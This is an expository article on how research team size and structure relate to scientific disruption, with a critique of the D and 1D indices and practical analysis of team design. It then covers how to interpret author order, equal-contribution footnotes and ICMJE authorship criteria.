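Under 1D, larger teams are more disruptive. The average rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors, and Huang and Xie found an increase in all four broad fields they examined and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the preprint's supplement gives it as 0.019, while the averages in the main text imply 0.06. The standard deviation of 1D between papers is about 0.15. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, since large teams may also have better resources or choose different topics. Their study covers only publications, so it does not test the 2019 results for patents and software.

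### The Davis paper

Lin and colleagues (2026) replied with an example from physics. In 1995 Anderson and colleagues produced the first Bose–Einstein condensate in a dilute gas, using rubidium atoms. Soon afterwards, Davis and colleagues used sodium to make one more than a hundred times larger. Both achievements contributed to the 2001 Nobel Prize. The Davis paper confirmed and extended the earlier result, so it should count as developing work, which fits its D of −0.55 but not its 1D of +0.61.

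The difference comes from the less famous references. The database holds 12 of the journal articles that Davis and colleagues cited, and the reply gives scores for four of them.

| Reference in the Davis paper | Approximate citations | Score against that reference |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, condensate in rubidium | over 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Bradley and colleagues, parallel work in lithium | over 2,000 | −0.04 |
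| Petrich and colleagues, magnetic trap | 350 | +0.89 |
| Adams and colleagues, optical trap | 150 | +0.96 |

Each of the 12 references has the same weight in 1D, so the papers on traps count as much as the discovery that Davis and colleagues built on.

Lin and colleagues show that this will happen to most highly cited papers. The score against a reference is negative only when more than half of the papers citing the focal paper also cite that reference. A paper with 1,000 citations therefore cannot have a negative score against any reference with fewer than 500, however much it depended on that reference. If the reference has only 50, the score must be at least 0.9. Because most papers cite a few famous works and many little-known ones, the average score is usually positive.

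The same reasoning weakens part of their own interpretation. They take the high scores against the two trap papers as a sign that Davis and colleagues departed from earlier methods. But if the references have far fewer citations than the Davis paper, those scores would be high whether or not it departed from earlier methods.

The Davis paper is one of many such cases. Of the 107 Nobel papers with negative D scores, 106 have positive scores under 1D, so almost no prize-winning paper counts as developing under that index.

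Huang and Xie also define a form of 1D that gives more weight to highly cited references. For the four references in the table, it gives roughly −0.3, much closer to D, although the other eight references could change that. They report their team-size results only for the equal-weight form. Repeating the analysis with the weighted form would show how much of the large-team advantage comes from rarely cited references.

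### What prize-winning papers can test

Huang and Xie support 1D mainly with evidence from prizes. They took six lists of celebrated papers and checked how often each index ranked those papers above ordinary ones. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a random paper from the list outscores a random ordinary paper, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| List | Papers tested | D | 1D |
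|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* Milestones (physics) | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

1D is clearly better at finding celebrated papers. On the last two lists, D ranks celebrated papers below ordinary ones more often than above them, so a high D is not a reliable sign of quality.

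But the lists separate celebrated papers from ordinary ones, while the team-size question depends on distinguishing disruptive papers from developing ones. Prize committees reward both kinds, as the Davis paper shows. Lin and colleagues (2026) make this point with a test on 511 Nobel papers. In their sample, D scored 0.78 and 1D scored 0.97. When they ignored D's sign, which marks a paper as disruptive or developing, and used only its distance from zero, its score rose to 0.89. Success at predicting Nobel Prizes is therefore not evidence that an index can tell the two kinds apart.

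1D may do so well simply because its formula gives high scores to papers with many more citations than the works they cite, and prize-winning papers are usually among the most cited in their fields. Huang and Xie checked that the number of references could not explain their result, since it gave figures between 0.31 and 0.65 when used alone. They report no similar check for the number of citations. If citation counts alone scored 0.95 on these lists, 1D would add very little. Since large teams' papers attract more citations on average, the rise in 1D with team size could also partly reflect citation counts.

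A fairer test would use papers that experts had sorted into disruptive and developing. The 2019 study's survey did this, but only on a small scale.

### Comparing papers with the same number of references

Lin and colleagues (2026) also compared papers that had the same number of references, using 9.4 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2015. This method avoids deleting anything.

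They report that, at a given team size, 1D rises as reference lists get longer. Huang and Xie also found that 1D rises over much of the range of list lengths, though they think this may reflect a difference between papers rather than a mechanical effect. Either way, 1D scores are still linked to list length, and if large teams cite more, the link now favours them.

Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend in D as reference lists lengthened, while Huang and Xie found a steep drop up to about 30 references. The two groups drew different samples from the same database, and neither explains the disagreement in its preprint. Someone with access to the data could probably settle it quickly by running both analyses on one set of papers.

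Lin and colleagues then looked at papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. At each of these counts, papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the lowest 5% for D, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more. Differences in the number of references cannot explain this result, which supports half of the 2019 title, that large teams develop.

The comparison does not establish that small teams disrupt. A paper outside the lowest 5% may be highly disruptive, but it is much more likely to score near zero. Solo papers also receive fewer citations, and papers with few citations tend to score near zero. Large teams could therefore be more common in both the lowest and highest 5%, and the comparison would look the same.

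In the 2019 data, solo papers were far more likely than ten-author papers to be in the top 5%, but Wu and colleagues did not hold the length of reference lists constant. Lin and colleagues did not report the top 5% for the same papers, though they could have. For a funder looking for breakthroughs, the most useful next result would be a comparison of the top 5% that holds both reference-list length and citation counts constant. Until someone publishes it, D and 1D provide no good reason to prefer a team of three to a team of ten.

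## Choosing the size and structure of a research team

A manager has to work out how many people a project needs from the project itself, because disruption scores don't settle the question. One way is to list the essential skills and equipment, estimate how much work it will take to coordinate the people who supply them, decide who may change the project's direction, and then compare one large team with several small ones. Research on team structure helps with some of these decisions, although nearly all of it is correlational.

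### Essential skills and equipment

The skills a project requires set the minimum size of its team. For example, a group testing whether a new compound improves sleep in mice needs someone to make the compound, someone to implant electrodes and someone to analyse the recordings. Two people are enough if one can do both the surgery and the analysis, and one might be enough if the compound can also be bought. Researchers have specialized as knowledge has accumulated, so a project that requires many skills will usually need several people.

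A skill can be essential without requiring another team member. If the project needs a statistician for two weeks, paying a consultant is cheaper than keeping one on the team for two years. An instrument that only one laboratory owns may require a collaboration, but perhaps with only one person from that laboratory. A person does not belong on the team if the project would finish only slightly later without them.

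### Coordination costs

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twelve people form 66 pairs in a single team, but only 12 pairs if they are split into four teams of three. If each pair within a team talks for half an hour a week, these conversations take 33 hours a week in the single team and 6 hours in total across the four smaller teams.

| Arrangement of 12 people | Pairs that talk | Average hours per person per week |
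|---|---|---|
| One team, everyone talks to everyone | 66 | 5.5 |
| One team, everyone talks only to a coordinator | 11 | 0.9 |
| Four teams of three, whose leads also talk to each other | 18 | 1.5 |
| Four separate teams of three | 12 | 1.0 |

The figure of 66 is an upper limit, since most large teams do not need every pair to talk. A coordinator saves time overall but spends 5.5 hours a week in conversations and has to understand everyone's work. Linking small teams through their leads is a compromise. Scientific American's *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small* calls this a multiteam system and warns that members have to balance their own team's work against the needs of the whole.

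Half an hour per pair is also too low for people who do not share a vocabulary. Steve Kozlowski, an organizational psychologist, told The Conversation that coordination is harder in large interdisciplinary groups because members' training gives them different assumptions. Business-school research summarized by the University of Surrey found that larger teams and more diverse teams each did better, but teams that were both extremely large and extremely diverse had fewer citations.

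Coordination may also affect which ideas a team pursues. *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026) compared papers by the meaning of their text and found that larger teams' work fitted more closely into established lines of research. The proposed reason is that people who have to coordinate fall back on familiar terms and standard methods. This is plausible, but the text comparison did not measure coordination.

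Some experimental evidence suggests that the best group size depends on the task. *Why working in big groups won't help you solve big problems* (Lebowitz, 2015) describes an online game, run by Jesse Shore and colleagues, in which players prepared for a simulated terrorist attack. Working together helped them gather information, but pairs and very small groups were better at finding the solution. A short game is weak evidence about how to run a three-year project, but a manager could reasonably have many people collect data and only a few interpret it.

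### Who may change direction

Large teams find it harder to change course. The sociologist John Walsh told The Conversation that small teams can take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. He also said it was unclear whether small teams start with bolder ideas or are just quicker to follow up a surprise. If speed is the reason, a larger team might get some of the same benefit by letting a few members change the plan without everyone's agreement.

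Evidence conflicts on how many team members should share the leading work. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, studied 89,575 reports of who did what on papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. They counted anyone who did work such as conceiving the study, designing it, supervising or writing as a leader. The lead ratio is the number of leaders divided by the number of authors, so a ten-author paper with four leaders has a ratio of 0.4, which is about average. They call teams with a high ratio flat and those with a low ratio tall.

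Xu and colleagues then trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers that did not report roles. Papers from flatter teams more often linked topics that rarely appear together, scored as more disruptive, and received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after 20. These patterns held when comparing the same person's work in flatter and taller teams of the same size. Supporting members published more in flat teams, while leaders published more in tall ones.

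The estimated ratios correlated at 0.66 with the reported ones, so they captured less than half of the variation between teams. The model also used authors' career age and past citations to estimate who led. Some of the apparent effect of sharing leadership could therefore come from who was on the team, although the regressions controlled for career age. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the causality is unclear.

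Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, found the opposite for disruption. They used contribution reports from 141,550 papers in PLOS journals, about three-quarters of them in medicine or biomedical research, and counted as idea-givers only those listed as having "conceived and designed the experiments". They matched teams of the same size, field and year, with similar reference counts and similarly experienced idea-givers. Teams in which more than half the members were idea-givers ranked 2.4 percentiles lower for disruption than teams in which half or fewer were. The gap was 5.1 percentiles between teams with more than 80% idea-givers and teams with 20% or fewer.

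Citations were highest when about 70% of members supplied ideas, but this is a poor target for a manager because going from 50% to 70% raises predicted citations by less than 1%, according to the study's coefficients.

Differences in method could explain the conflict over disruption. Xu and colleagues counted writing and supervising as leadership, so a team could be flat by their measure even if one person had the idea. Zhao and colleagues excluded papers on which every author did every kind of work, which removed the flattest teams. They also did not compare papers by the same author. Xu and colleagues have released their contribution data, so someone could test both definitions on the same papers. Until then, neither study justifies a fixed ratio. A manager can decide based on how likely the plan is to change. If it probably will, the people who see the results first should have some authority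 over what happens next.

### One large team or several small ones

Suppose a funder can pay 12 people for three years and believes that a team of three has a 10% chance of solving a problem. The chance that four such teams all fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of at least one success. If the funder needs just one success, a single team of 12 is the better choice only if its chance of solving the problem is above 34%.

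This calculation assumes that three people can cover all the essential skills. If the problem requires five specialists, four separate teams of three will all fail. The calculation also assumes that four small teams cost the same as one large team, although each small team may need its own expensive instrument.

The most doubtful assumption is that the attempts are independent. Suppose all four teams rely on a new method that has a 20% chance of working, and each team has a 50% chance of success if the method works. Each team's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 34% to 19%. Four teams chosen by the same panel, trained in the same laboratory and using the same data may be closer to one attempt than to four. To get the benefit of several teams, a funder has to fund different approaches and let the teams work separately.

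The value of a second success also matters. If four teams are looking for the same vaccine, only one needs to succeed. If they are working on four different diseases and every success is equally valuable, the funder should compare expected successes. Together, the four teams average 0.4 successes, so one large team that can produce only one success would need a 40% chance to match them.

Some evidence for dividing researchers into smaller teams does not depend on the disputed disruption index. *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology* (2023) searched 87.9 million papers published between 1800 and 2020 for those that introduced a new scientific concept. The chance of introducing one rose as teams grew from one author to two, then fell with each additional author. In 6.6 million US patents, the chance of introducing a new technology code also fell with team size. If the goal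 is a new concept, five pairs look better than one team of ten, though the comparison does not account for how much work went into each paper.

The Conversation also mentions studies by the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences that found diminishing returns as grants grew. The institute's researchers took this as a reason to fund more laboratories. But a laboratory can contain several teams, so these studies are only indirect evidence about team size.

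### Newcomers and synergy

Two large studies suggest that who is on a team matters as well as its size. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) examined more than 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020. Papers with a higher share of beginners, defined as authors with no earlier publications, ranked higher for disruption, and the pattern held within each team size, decade and broad field. Teams with more beginners also cited less-popular work and combined sources in more unusual ways. Large teams with many beginners were about as disruptive as small teams with many beginners.

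The overall correlation was only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in disruption rank. Papers with more beginners also received fewer citations on average. Errors in the records could affect these results too, because if a database splits an experienced author's publications between two profiles, the author will look like a beginner in one of them. Kamal and Baten give a manager some reason not to exclude newcomers from a risky project, but not enough reason to replace an experienced person whose skill is on the essential list.

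In *Synergy, not size*, a preprint covering 14.3 million papers, Zheng and Hou (2025) claim that synergy between team members, rather than size alone, explains most of the relationship between team size and disruption. They inferred synergy from how common each team size is in a field instead of measuring it, assuming that researchers choose the sizes that work best. By this reasoning, the best size is one in philosophy, four in physics and about six in biology. But funding rules, equipment and custom also affect team size, and nobody has tested whether the inferred scores match how well teams work together.

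Their main result, that synergy accounts for 75–85% of the link between size and disruption, has a more basic problem. Every team of five in the same field gets the same synergy score, however well its members work together. The score is just another way of expressing team size, so it cannot show that synergy matters more than size.

The preprint also reports that papers with a "key author", meaning someone in the top 10% of their field for past disruption, citations or number of papers, scored 561% higher on disruption. The percentage is large mainly because the average score is close to zero. The difference after matching was 0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1. Authors with highly disruptive earlier work raised the score by about that much, while highly cited authors lowered it by the same amount. Zheng and Hou note that the matching cannot remove all differences in the quality of the research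 or the resources behind it.

### Working at a distance

If an essential specialist lives elsewhere, the manager has to choose between a remote team and a less qualified local one. Lin, Frey and Wu compared remote teams, whose members worked in different places, with teams on one site in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022 preprint; revised version published in *Nature*, 2023). In every field, period and team size studied, remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs. Their members worked together mostly on late, technical tasks and less often on conceiving ideas or designing the research.

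Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference for international teams. These teams ranked about 3.3 percentiles lower for disruption than teams from one country, after controls for team size and field, but received slightly more citations. Neither comparison shows what would happen if the same team moved into one building. People may collaborate remotely because a project is already well defined and only needs a particular technique, and such a project would be less disruptive wherever the team worked. An inexpensive precaution is to bring everyone together to choose the question and design the study, then let them do the technical work from home.

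### Team size and the stage of an idea

Team size may also depend on how far an idea has developed. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested to The Conversation that an unconventional idea starts with a few people and attracts money and more researchers if it survives their first tests. If so, small teams produce more disruptive papers because they work on ideas at an earlier stage, and shrinking a team would not make its work more disruptive.

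*Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes how Roy Fielding developed REST, a set of design principles for systems such as the web, mostly with his adviser Dick Taylor. Larger teams in universities and companies later refined and standardized REST. The paper presents this case as evidence that small teams disrupt, but the case fits Galesic's explanation just as well.

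*Principles of scientific research team formation and evolution* (2014) presents a statistical model in which large teams begin as small ones. Researchers form small core teams at random, and productive teams then attract more members. The model reproduces the distribution of team sizes over 50 years. It covers how teams grow, not how ideas develop, so it shows only that large teams could plausibly form this way.

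Small teams introduce more new concepts, but this finding does not distinguish between the two explanations, because introducing a concept is by definition an early stage of work on it. The same-author comparison by Wu and colleagues does not distinguish between them either, because it does not account for the choice of project.

Under either explanation, a project that depends on an untested idea should usually start with the smallest team that covers the essential skills. The manager can decide in advance what result would justify adding people. Starting small is a poor plan when the first useful test requires a large team, as with a particle detector, or when a delay would cause serious problems.

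### Why teamwork draws inventors into large firms

The best arrangement for one employer may not be best for everyone. Kim and colleagues model how teamwork affects where inventors work. In their model, each inventor can work alone or with one colleague from the same firm. Some pairs work much better together than others, and the firm assigns each inventor to the best available partner. A larger firm has more possible pairs, so its inventors are more likely to get an exceptional match.

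The expected productivity of an inventor's best match grows as n^(1/γ), where n is the number of inventors in the firm and γ is lower when exceptional matches are more common. Using US patents, Kim and colleagues estimate γ at 25.4 for 1976–1999 and 14.2 for 2000–2018. At these values, doubling the number of inventors raises the expected productivity of the best match by about 2.8% in the earlier period and 5.0% in the later one. Large firms therefore gain more from hiring, wages rise, and small firms shrink or close.

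This can harm innovation elsewhere because firms learn from each other's work, an effect called knowledge spillover. In the model, one more inventor adds more to spillovers in a small firm than in a large one. Firms ignore this benefit when they hire because it goes to other firms. The model predicts that the rise of teamwork increased total innovative output by 11% but reduced spillovers by 8.3%. Kim and colleagues conclude that subsidies for small firms and new entrants are more beneficial now than in the past.

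The size of these effects is doubtful. The model predicts that the share of inventors working at firms with at least 145 inventors would rise from 33% to 79%, but in the data it rose only to 44%. The result also depends on the benefits of teamwork having increased after 2000. In the March 2026 version, the estimated increase was 0.031 for all firms, but excluding firms with a single inventor reduced it to 0.001, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The strength of spillovers comes from another study rather than the paper's own estimates. The August 2026 version, *Ideas and Firm Dynamics When It Takes Two to Tango*, reports in its abstract that misallocation increased sixfold. In the March version, the gap between actual and best possible output grew only from 8.4% to 9.6%, though the gap in spillovers roughly quadrupled.

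All teams in the model are pairs, so the model gives no support for large teams. It does suggest that large organizations have an advantage, because people in them have more potential partners. A research manager in a big institute could use that advantage by letting researchers choose collaborators across departments while keeping each project small.

### What a randomized test would need

Except for the game with the simulated attack, the evidence on team structure consists of correlations and models fitted to them. Matching and same-author comparisons remove some differences between teams, but people still chose their own collaborators and projects.

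To test the effect of team size, a funder could recruit researchers willing to work in either a large or a small team, form groups of 12, and randomly assign each group to work as one team or as four separate teams of three. Each group would need the same total budget, set of problems, and access to equipment. The funder would have to define success before the work began, ask experts to judge the results without seeing the bylines, and check again after ten years or more to allow for late recognition.

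Such a trial would be too large for most funders to afford. If the four small teams had a 34% chance of at least one success between them and the large team had a 20% chance, detecting the difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 154 groups in each arm, or nearly 3,700 researchers in total.

Testing the stage explanation directly might be cheaper. A funder could take small teams that already had a promising first result and randomly choose half to receive money for more members immediately, while the rest stayed small for another two years. If both halves produced equally disruptive work, the number of people would matter less than the stage at which they joined.

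## What the order of authors reveals

After a team publishes, the people who judge its members often have little more than the byline to go on. A committee may assume that the first author did most of the work and the last author ran the laboratory, which is usually right in cell biology but often wrong in economics. Before guessing who did what, it is safer to find out the field's convention, check whether the names are in alphabetical order, and read any footnotes about equal contribution and correspondence.

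### Conventions by field

In most fields, authors order their names by contribution. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) calls the most familiar version a "sentinel" order. The first author typically contributed most, the last author is the main supervisor, and the rest usually appear in decreasing order of contribution. The second of eight authors therefore probably did more than the fifth, but the eighth is unlikely to have done the least.

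| Field | Usual order | What a position suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and medical sciences | Main contributor first, supervisor last | Rough share of the work, except for the last author |
| Economics and mathematics | Often alphabetical | Little, unless the names are out of order |
| Experimental particle physics | Alphabetical list of the whole collaboration | Nothing |
| Machine learning | Usually main contributor first and supervisor last, with many exceptions | Depends on the paper |

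Author order needs the most careful interpretation in machine learning. Theory papers in the field often follow the alphabetical custom of mathematics, and some teams don't use a meaningful order at all. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, has a footnote stating that its eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order, so a committee could not use their positions to rank their contributions.

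Theoretical physicists also mix conventions. *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (2025) estimates that just over half of two-author papers in fundamental physics, excluding experimental work, list their authors alphabetically on purpose. Yet the last author had the longer career in 54% of these two-author papers, and the first author in only 40%. If all the authors had ignored seniority, the two figures should have been about equal.

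### Checking for alphabetical order

Names can also fall into alphabetical order by chance. If n authors choose their order for reasons unrelated to the alphabet, the probability that it is alphabetical is 1 in n!, where n! is the number of ways to arrange n names. That is 1 in 2 for two authors, 1 in 6 for three and 1 in 120 for five.

Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark publish a biology paper. Adams ran the experiments, Baker helped with the analysis and Clark supervised, so they list their names in that order, which is also alphabetical. An economist on a hiring committee might treat the three as equals, and Adams would lose the credit for leading the work. A biologist reading an economics paper by three people with the same names could make the opposite mistake, taking Adams for the leader and Clark for the supervisor when Clark had the idea and did most of the work.

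Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, separated deliberate from accidental cases in 19.6 million papers with more than one author. If a is the share of n-author papers in alphabetical order, the share that are so deliberately is

p = (a − 1/n!) / (1 − 1/n!).

If half of a field's three-author papers list their authors alphabetically, 40% of the papers do so deliberately and 10% by chance. Across all fields, the share of papers that deliberately used alphabetical order fell from 8.9% in 1981 to 3.7% in 2011. In 2007–2011 it was above half in only four categories: mathematics, economics, business and finance, and particle physics.

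If p is the share of papers that intentionally list authors alphabetically, the probability that an alphabetical list of three authors is intentional is p / (p + (1 − p)/6).

| Field | Papers deliberately in alphabetical order | Chance that an alphabetical three-author list is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73% | 94% |
| Economics | 58% | 89% |
| Computer science, theory and methods | 33% | 74% |
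| All fields, 2011 | 3.7% | 19% |

The last column is approximate because Waltman's shares cover papers with any number of authors, but the difference between the fields is large enough to be useful. If Adams, Baker and Clark are listed in that order, the alphabetical order is probably deliberate in economics and coincidental in biology. If the field does not settle the question, the candidate's other papers might. When the candidate's name always falls in its alphabetical place, whoever the coauthors are, the order is probably deliberate.

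Alphabetical ordering has kept declining, even in the fields where it was most common. *Order and disorder*, an analysis of articles from 2010 to 2024, found downward trends in economics, philosophy, education and mathematics. Only slightly over 10% of mathematics papers with five or more authors listed them alphabetically. Chance alone would produce less than 1%, so most of these papers used alphabetical order deliberately.

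Some author lists are only partly alphabetical. If the order is Smith, Adams, Baker, Clark, Davis, the first author probably led the project and the other four made similar contributions. Waltman measures how alphabetical a list is with the score 2m/(n − 1) − 1, where n is the number of authors and m is the number of neighbouring pairs in alphabetical order. A fully alphabetical list scores 1, and lists ordered without regard to the alphabet average 0. Smith's paper has three of its four pairs in order, so it scores 0.5. Partial ordering is most common in fields with big teams, such as nuclear physics.

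Automatic checks for alphabetical order can fail on very long author lists. Waltman's program classified only 2.7% of papers with more than 50 authors as fully alphabetical. He inspected 30 of the others, and 12 seemed to be in alphabetical order. Their authors had sometimes treated prefixes such as "de" and "van" differently than his program did.

In economics, author names out of alphabetical order are more informative than names in alphabetical order. About 15% of two-author pairs reverse the order to show that the first author contributed more, according to *What's in a name?* (Schoder, 2018), an article for the American Economic Association. If surnames are unrelated to contribution, the author with the earlier surname should have contributed more on about another 15% of papers. Those papers are among the 85% in alphabetical order, and a reader can't tell which they are.

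### The advantage of an early surname

Alphabetical order always puts the same people first, even though it looks neutral. Einav and Yariv (2006) found in *What's in a Surname?* that, among faculty at the top 35 economics departments in the United States, those with earlier surname initials were more likely to have tenure at the top ten departments and to be fellows of the Econometric Society. The differences remained after controls for country of origin, ethnicity, religion and department. At the top five departments, each letter closer to A was associated with about a 1% higher probability of tenure, according to a passage quoted in *I should have changed my name to Aaron A. Aardvark* (2017).

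Einav and Yariv repeated the analysis for psychology, where alphabetical order is not the norm, and found no relationship between surname and tenure. This fits their explanation that the ordering custom is responsible, and makes it less likely that early surnames help in every field, for instance because committees read applications from A to Z. The evidence is still a correlation, though, and economics and psychology differ in other ways.

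Citation habits could produce the effect. When a paper has three or more authors, later writers often name only the first and replace the rest with "et al." The economist Debraj Ray once heard someone recommend a "wonderful paper" by Banerjee et al. that he had co-written, as he and Arthur Robson recount in a blog post, *Certified Random* (2016). Surnames early in the alphabet also appear near the top of reference lists, where readers are more likely to notice them.

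### Random order

In a later article, Ray and Robson (2018) propose "certified random order," in which coauthors draw their order at random and put the symbol ⓡ between their names to show it. Authors could always randomize and say so in a footnote, but the symbol can also go in reference lists, so it reaches people who see only the citation.

Using the symbol would also make the other orders more informative. Schoder gives the example of two imaginary coauthors, Austen and Byron. Under the alphabetical custom, "Austen and Byron" could mean they did equal work or Austen did more. If equal contributors used the symbol, the same byline without it would mean Austen did more. Ray and Robson's model predicts that the practice would spread through a field that uses alphabetical order, even if journals did not adopt it together.

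Schoder raises two objections. The first is that the model has only two authors. Larger teams would have to decide whether to randomize all the names or only those of people who did similar amounts of work, and one symbol may not make clear which they chose. The second is that authors could cheat by using the symbol while putting the alphabetically earliest surname first. A journal could prevent this by drawing the order itself.

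Random order is also fair only on average. A pair who write ten papers together will probably each come first several times, but if a young economist has one important paper, a coin toss decides whether others cite it under her name. *Alphabetical name ordering is discriminatory and harmful to collaborations* (Weber, 2018) suggests that people who often work together take turns, which removes the luck. None of this helps with papers already in print, but a committee judging economists can at least refuse to give extra credit for coming first in an alphabetical list.

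### Footnotes on equal contribution and correspondence

A footnote can change what an author's position means, most commonly by labeling two or more authors as equal contributors. Xu (2026), in *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship*, collected about 480,000 biomedical papers with this label from 2010 to 2024. The yearly number rose sharply after 2017 and reached 94,690 in 2024. In the median journal, the share of papers with the label rose from about 19% in 2015 to 30% in 2024.

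The label covers two authors in 73% of these papers and three in another 17%. Most labelled authors are near the start of the byline and a smaller group are near the end, so the label usually means joint first authorship and sometimes joint supervision. A committee should normally treat both joint first authors as first authors. One name still has to be listed first, and *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* notes that this choice can remain contentious even when the authors share the label.

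How much the label means depends on where it appears. In 33 journals, the median yearly share of papers carrying it was at least 40% between 2020 and 2024, and in one journal it was 83%. The label may be little more than routine there. Its use also differs between countries. In 2024, China published 13 times as many labelled papers as in 2015, while the Netherlands and Taiwan published three to four times as many.

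Xu could count only labels that publishers had recorded in machine-readable form. The true number is higher, because some labels appear only in the text or a PDF footnote. Some of the growth may also come from publishers recording the labels more consistently, so the data are better evidence that the practice is common than of how fast it has spread.

The other common footnote identifies the corresponding author, who deals with the journal and answers readers' questions. In laboratory sciences this is often the supervisor. Waltman found that more than a third of papers in the years before 2012 had a corresponding author other than the first author, and the proportion was rising. He thinks this suggests that the corresponding author may also have contributed something important. But a team may simply choose whoever will keep the same email address longest. About a third of the papers in Xu's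 collection have two or more corresponding authors, which makes the role even harder to interpret.

### Who writes which section

Byline order is the authors' claim about who did what. One way to test it is to look for traces they left while writing. In *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Yang, Pei and Wu (2025) did this with files written in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use. LaTeX lets writers define shortcuts, called macros, for symbols and phrases they use often. People tend to reuse their macros from one paper to the next, so a macro can help identify who wrote the text.

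The method has three steps:

1. List the macros that each author has used in earlier papers.
2. Find those macros in a new joint paper and assign each one to the author who has used it before, splitting the credit if several have.
3. Divide each author's total by the number of macros assigned to anyone.

In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, 40 macros matched Lindner's history and 8 matched Huber's, so the method assigns 5/6 of the writing to Lindner and 1/6 to Huber. But Lindner had 195 macros on record and Huber only 26. The paper contains 21% of Lindner's known macros and 31% of Huber's, so part of the gap may reflect Lindner's habit of using more macros.

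Yang and colleagues applied the method to 730,914 papers from 1991 to 2023. They analyzed author position in the 411,808 papers where they could trace an author to at least one major section. First authors contributed most, and contributions fell with position, except that in large teams last authors contributed more than those in the middle. Contributions fell steeply with position in computer science but barely in economics, as one would expect if many economists list their names alphabetically.

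First authors concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors gave more of their effort to introductions and discussions. Yang and colleagues compared how each person divided their own writing between sections, so last authors did not necessarily write most of the introduction. Suppose a first author has 40 macros in a paper, 10 of them in the introduction, and the last author has 8, with 4 in the introduction. The last author is more focused on the introduction, with half of their macros there compared with a quarter of the first author's, but the first author still wrote more of it.

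Yang and colleagues cite the decline with author position as evidence that their method works, so the same decline cannot also be strong evidence that author order is accurate. Their comparison with about 1,270 published statements of who did what is a better check. Of the people the method identified as writers, 88% had reported writing, but the method missed 31% of those who had. They also compared their estimates with editing records for two papers. The correlation was 0.50, but with only 14 data points it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

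The method is biased against newcomers, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A student writing a first paper has no earlier macros to match. If the student borrows the supervisor's, the method credits the supervisor with the student's writing. This bias could account for some of the difference between last and middle authors, since supervisors have the longest records. It cannot explain why first authors rank highest, because many of them are students, and the bias would lower their totals.

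Macros also reveal nothing about work done outside the LaTeX file, such as building the apparatus, writing the code or suggesting the experiment. Nor do they show who rewrote ten pages of plain prose. Most biomedical researchers don't use LaTeX, so the study offers little direct evidence about the fields where the first-and-last convention is strongest. Researchers who treat last authors in those fields as leaders rely mainly on custom. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, for example, justifies doing so on the grounds that only 1.58% of the papers deliberately listed authors alphabetically. That rules out alphabetical order as an explanation for who comes last, but it does not show that the last author led the team.

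### Reading one byline

The study of macros lists its authors as Yang, Pei and Wu. The names are not in alphabetical order, so the order probably means something. Footnotes mark Yang and Pei as joint first authors, and Pei and Wu as corresponding authors. A reasonable guess is that Yang and Pei did most of the analysis, Wu supervised, and Pei had more responsibility than second place would suggest.

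The paper's contribution statement confirms that Yang and Pei analysed the data and built the models. It also credits Pei with building the initial dataset and Wu with leading the study's conception and the writing. The byline doesn't show who built the dataset, and a reader relying on the study's own averages would have guessed that Yang, as first author, did most of the writing.

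## Using contribution statements and authorship criteria

A contribution statement is a published note on which author did what. Authorship criteria are the rules for deciding whose names go in the byline. A committee needs to distinguish the two, because a byline can follow the criteria without showing who did the analysis, and a detailed statement may include someone who should not be an author.

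### Who qualifies as an author

The standard criteria in medicine come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which first published them in 1988. In the current version, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
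2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for the whole work, which means helping to resolve any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Suppose an engineer builds the apparatus for an experiment and changes jobs before anyone starts writing. Her work may well count as a substantial contribution to collecting the data, but she does not yet qualify as an author because she has not worked on the text or approved it. The project leader can't use this to exclude her, since the ICMJE rules say that everyone who made a substantial contribution should have the chance to help with the draft and approve it. If she declines, the authors should thank her in the acknowledgments and specify what she did.

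The criteria also exclude people who only obtained the funding or provided general supervision of the research group. A department head who did both would not qualify as an author, even if he also corrected the grammar in the draft.

The team has to apply the authorship criteria itself, ideally while planning the project. ICMJE does not define a "substantial" contribution, so two honest teams could reach different decisions about whether the same engineer qualifies as an author.

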